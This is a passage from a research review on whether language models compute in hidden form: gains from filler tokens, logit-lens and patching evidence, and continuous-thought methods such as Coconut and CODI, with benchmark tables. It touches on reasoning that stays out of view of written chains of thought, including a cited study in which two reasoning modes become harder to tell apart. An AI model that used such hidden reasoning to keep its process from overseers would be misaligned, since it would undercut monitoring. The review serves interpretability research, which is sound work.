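| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
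| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Repeats were generally more reliable than filler, especially for weaker models. Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model to gain from them, so the ability existed for some time before anyone measured it. Very long filler often reduced the benefit.

The gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning. When allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler provided only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Greenblatt also notes that both problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and that filler may help only with arithmetic.

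Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains on a wider range of tasks. They tested two large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
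| Give one letter of a capital city or element the model must first identify | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations (easier version for Kimi K2) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations but only one or two on Greenblatt's problems, so a model that seems unable to use filler on one test may benefit greatly from it on another.

The large gain on the equations is surprising because each step needs the result of the previous one. In one example, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the model has to compute twice cad minus 29, so the values run 50, 100, 79, 158, 129. Dots can't increase the number of sequential steps that the layers allow. But DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and already solved 31% of the problems without filler, so a chain of this length can fit into one pass. The dots may make the individual steps more reliable, for instance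 by giving the model more positions at which to find the right variable among several irrelevant ones.

A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in words, to produce only filler before its answer, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

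These studies had all appeared by July 2026, so they don't cover the models released later that year.

### Does filler only change the prompt?

Language models are sensitive to wording. A prompt that mentions "extra space to process the problem" might improve answers simply by suggesting that the problem deserves care. Greenblatt tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
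|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
| Promise of filler, but none given | 45.8% |

Accuracy depended on whether the prompt included filler, and hardly at all on how the prompt described it. As a further check, Brauer's group put the filler before the question instead of after it, and the models gained nothing. The prompt was just as odd and long, but a model can't work on a question at positions that come before it.

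The objection is stronger for other models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks and found gains of up to 13 points, but the best type of filler differed between models. In one set of multiplication tests, Qwen3 235B scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy to almost zero and led the model to write at length instead of giving short answers. The paper concludes that some filler changes how the model behaves, in addition to any hidden computation. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic, where filler lowered its score by 21 points and repeats raised it by 15.

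Changes in behaviour may also explain some of the gains in small models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) added untrained filler to models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't fit well with Greenblatt's finding that weaker models gain little. But the 12.4-point gain is the best result from six types of filler tried at many lengths. The models were also given no example questions, so the filler may have partly helped with the answer format.

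Placement also affected accuracy here. Filler worked best just before the word "Answer:". Accuracy fell sharply when the filler came after that word, probably because the model tended to continue the filler instead of answering.

### Reading the computation behind the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for direct evidence of computation in the hidden states at the dots. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. If the highest-scoring number matches a step in the calculation, the model has probably computed that step by that layer.

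When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The group then tried to recover such values without knowing in advance what to look for. They ranked the tokens by their combined scores across all the dots and later layers. For equations that DeepSeek V3 solved correctly, the value of the middle variable was among the top two numbers 82% of the time. Both atomic numbers took the top two places only 35% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified both in 82% of cases from a list of the top 50 tokens. It relied partly on other words in the list, such as element names, and its success rate fell to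 36% when those words were removed.

A value can be readable in a hidden state without having any effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer's group ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the information that attention had stored at the dots for one question, the donor, into the model's run on the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. In a similar test with equations, it rose from 236th to 15th.

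The copied information usually didn't decide the answer by itself. The model switched to the donor's answer on 13% of the fact questions and 6% of the equations. On the equations, its answer changed 35% of the time, mostly to one that was wrong for both questions.

It also mattered which positions were copied. For sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots, copying all the filler positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable moved it up by 65, while copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. This is good evidence that the model uses the values the logit lens finds, at least on tasks where each step is a number or a name. The logit lens would miss any computation that doesn't correspond to a word in the vocabulary.

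Brauer's group also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. Without filler, the steps of the calculation appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The computation over dots therefore looked more like one ordinary pass spread over extra positions than like a written derivation. However, the group based this on a visual comparison of 500 examples from a single task.

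## What changes when thoughts are vectors instead of words?

A model that thinks in vectors can do more sequential computation without reducing each step to a single token. On arithmetic, this can improve a small model's answers, though usually by less than written reasoning does. Vectors did better than written reasoning on some logic puzzles, but nearly all of that gain came from the training and remained when researchers removed the vectors.

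### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known method, Coconut (short for "Chain of Continuous Thought"). Instead of choosing a token and feeding back its embedding, Coconut feeds back the model's last hidden state:

1. The program places a marker after the question to start the thoughts.
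2. The model's last hidden state at the marker becomes the first continuous thought, which is the next input.
3. The model processes that vector, and its new last hidden state becomes the second thought.
4. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Six thoughts therefore add about 72 layers of depth. Six generated words would add the same depth but pass on less information.

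Training starts with ordinary written solutions. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Each later stage replaces another step until no written steps are left. The training loss excludes the thoughts, so a vector only has to help predict what follows and need not encode the step it replaced.

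Coconut differs from Quiet-STaR in four main ways:

| | Quiet-STaR | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| What goes back into the model | The chosen token | The whole last hidden state |
| Sampling | Several thoughts at each position, with rewards for the better ones | None, so training signals can flow back through the vectors |
| Where thoughts occur | After every token | In one block between question and answer |
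| Training material | Ordinary web text | Questions with written solutions |

Coconut depends heavily on the written solutions. When Hao and colleagues skipped the earlier stages and trained GPT-2 with continuous thoughts only, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for GPT-2 trained to answer immediately.

### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle might state that every dax is a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax. The model must then decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, which means finding the right path among dead ends. These are the scores for GPT-2:

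| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens, trained without written solutions | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with pauses instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

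Coconut scored 19.5 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA but 8.8 points lower on GSM8K. It used fewer tokens on both, with about 8 per GSM8K problem compared with 25 for written reasoning.

On ProsQA, the staged training alone reached 95.5%, so continuous thoughts can account for very little of the gain. On GSM8K, the staged training added 5.1 points over answering immediately, pauses added another 2.5, and continuous thoughts added 10.0 more than pauses. Pauses already supply the extra width, so those 10 points probably come from depth and the information in the vectors.

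Coconut's advantages shrink in larger models. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach repeated the ProsQA experiment in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). With GPT-2, Coconut scored 99.0% and written reasoning 85.3%, but with a 1.7-billion-parameter model the scores were 100% and 98.3%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). It scored 30.1% when answering at once, 35.7% with Coconut and 59.4% with written reasoning. An earlier group had reported 45.3% for the same model with Coconut, still well below written reasoning.

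CODI, a method from 2025, does better on arithmetic. The same model solves each training problem twice, once in words and once with continuous thoughts. Training pushes its hidden state at a key token in the second run towards the one from the first. This self-distillation replaces Coconut's stages. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on GSM8K, CODI scored 42.2% with GPT-2, about the same as written reasoning at 41.6%. With Llama 3.2 1B it scored 56.0%, 3.4 points below written reasoning.

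### Do the answers depend on the vectors?

Removing the thoughts from a trained model gives a more direct test. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this with three versions of GPT-2:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
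| Pauses with Coconut's stages | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On ProsQA, the answers depended on the trained weights. Other studies support this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four fine-tuned models, and none lost more than one point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the thoughts early and found that the models rarely needed any of them. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random noise much larger than the vectors, and most methods still solved the puzzles. The exception was CoLaR, which trains each vector to match an average of several written tokens. Without the vectors, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

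The vectors matter more on arithmetic, but removing them exaggerates their benefit. Without thoughts, Coconut scores 7.7%, less than half of what GPT-2 scores after training to answer immediately, so removing them probably disrupts the model as well as depriving it of computation. Adding noise did less damage, lowering the score of Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B from about 34% to about 20% in a test by Cui and colleagues.

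Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by training each model to answer immediately, after reasoning in words, and after continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut's continuous thoughts then made almost no difference compared with answering immediately (0.3 points worse with GPT-2 and 0.9 better with Llama). CODI's improved the score by 5.9 points with GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 with Llama. Learning all three ways of answering may have weakened the continuous thoughts, but the results cast doubt on how much they help, even on arithmetic.

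Two studies of larger models found that accuracy depended little on what the vectors contain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, swapping them moved Coconut's accuracy from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. But the models had learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA, so they may never have needed them for MMLU.

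In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose chess moves after continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, though the moves were no closer to a chess engine's choices. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector or with noise of the same size made no difference, before or after reinforcement learning. Removing them made the model slightly worse, so the improvement was mostly in its weights. The model collapsed only when the thoughts were replaced with vectors of exact zeros.

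*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the vectors do guide the answer. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, and small edits to an early vector changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the type of edit. But the group chose the small edits to favour a particular answer, so those results show that a vector can influence the output, not that the model normally relies on it. Replacing all the thoughts with those from another question changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning.

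Aswal and colleagues similarly found that strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's vectors changed its answers on ProsQA, even though removing the vectors had almost no effect.

### Can one vector hold several steps at once?

A written step commits the model to particular words. Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous thought can instead represent several possible next steps, so Coconut explores all the branches of a puzzle in parallel, a strategy called breadth-first search.

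To look for it, they interrupted the thoughts and had the model write the next step in words. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87, even though the path to "rorpus" runs through "grimpus", not "lempus". The model had apparently still represented the "grimpus" branch after the first thought.

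Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the model with pauses, which feeds no vectors back, so the pattern is poor evidence that continuous thoughts carry out a search. Such a search also can't explain Coconut's high score on ProsQA, because the score stays high without the thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned Coconut model takes a shortcut. When they converted GPT-2's continuous thoughts into token scores, the final answer scored highest from the first step. In the model that reasoned in words, the correct next category scored highest early on, and the final answer did so only at the end. Coconut had probably found the answer while processing the question, then copied it from one thought to the next. Cui and colleagues found that one vector can encode several candidates, but the models drop some of them too early for a true breadth-first search.

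Small models trained from scratch behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a four-layer model on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. It scored 96.2% with its thoughts and 16.0% without them, and the vectors showed uncertainty between the correct next step and the alternatives. Longer vectors improved accuracy more than extra layers did, which fits the idea that each vector must hold several candidates. The group suspects that ordinary pretraining makes it harder for a vector to hold several candidates because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers.

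They also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds an average of token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability, back into the model. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the resulting hidden states were almost identical to those produced by the most likely token alone. But the averages were already close to one token, typically about as mixed as a 95–5 blend of two, so they held little information about other tokens that the model could lose.

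### What researchers can read in the vectors

Researchers can often read intermediate results from continuous thoughts on arithmetic problems by converting the thoughts into token scores, as Brauer's group did with dots. In one example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut has to calculate how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-scoring tokens for its successive thoughts included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

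To measure how often this works, they searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought for a complete known solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly and in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time. The search counted a solution as complete even if the numbers being combined appeared only in the question. For three of the four models, the vectors usually held only the results of each step, and when numbers from the question were excluded, the search found complete solutions for only 8% to 17% of correctly answered problems.

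Reading a solution that nobody knows in advance is harder. Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation could have produced each readable number, then changed a number in the question to see whether the result changed as predicted. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they recovered a full solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and 67% if each step had to pass all three. With Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

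As with dots, a readable number may have no effect on the answer. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in the model with pauses than in CODI, although CODI solved far more problems. The readable results also increasingly departed from the order of the written steps in later thoughts.

A thought's position matters for other kinds of information too. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2 to reason in two ways that led to nearly identical outputs. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the first of six thoughts, but with only 58% accuracy from the last (chance is 50%).

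### Repeating layers instead of adding positions

Looped models add depth by running the same layers several times at each position. A 24-layer model that runs its layers four times has a depth of 96 layers, with no extra positions or parameters. Every token gets the additional computation, as in Quiet-STaR. Unlike Coconut, a looped model can process all the positions of a training text in parallel, because no position depends on a finished thought from the previous one.

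Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models that reason in words, but Kshirsagar reports that it brought no significant gain to Ouro, a prominent looped language model. Ouro's developers say this was partly because the model was already near its limit and partly because the software handled a varying number of loops badly.

Looped models may also be harder to interpret. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a study that found no sign of step-by-step reasoning in another looped model's token scores, which became less meaningful as the number of loops grew.

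### Tokens without words

Abstract Chain-of-Thought combines features of Quiet-STaR and Coconut. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens with no meaning and trained the models to write up to 128 of them before an answer. As in Quiet-STaR, the model samples its thoughts one token at a time and learns from rewards. As in Coconut, the thoughts contain no words and come in one block before the answer, and training depends on written solutions. Each token can carry at most 6 bits from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next, because the model has only 64 to choose from.

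The new tokens mean nothing to the model at first, so training begins with a warm-up. The program places the abstract tokens between a written solution and the answer. An attention mask hides the written solution while the model predicts the answer, so any useful information in the solution has to pass through the abstract tokens. The model then learns to produce these tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning rewards the sequences that lead to good answers.

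The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts. The token counts include the answer:

| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens per problem | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 |
| Written steps removed gradually | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 |
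| Abstract tokens, with reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 |

With reinforcement learning, abstract tokens came within two points of written reasoning on MATH-500 and used less than a tenth as many tokens. But before reinforcement learning, they scored slightly lower on MATH-500 than a method that gradually removes the written steps without replacing them. Ramji and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to that method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final score depends on the abstract tokens.

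The order of the tokens affects the answers. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6%. On AIME 2025, a much harder maths competition, the model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning. But at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens it generated per problem could be abstract, so it was still writing at length in ordinary text.
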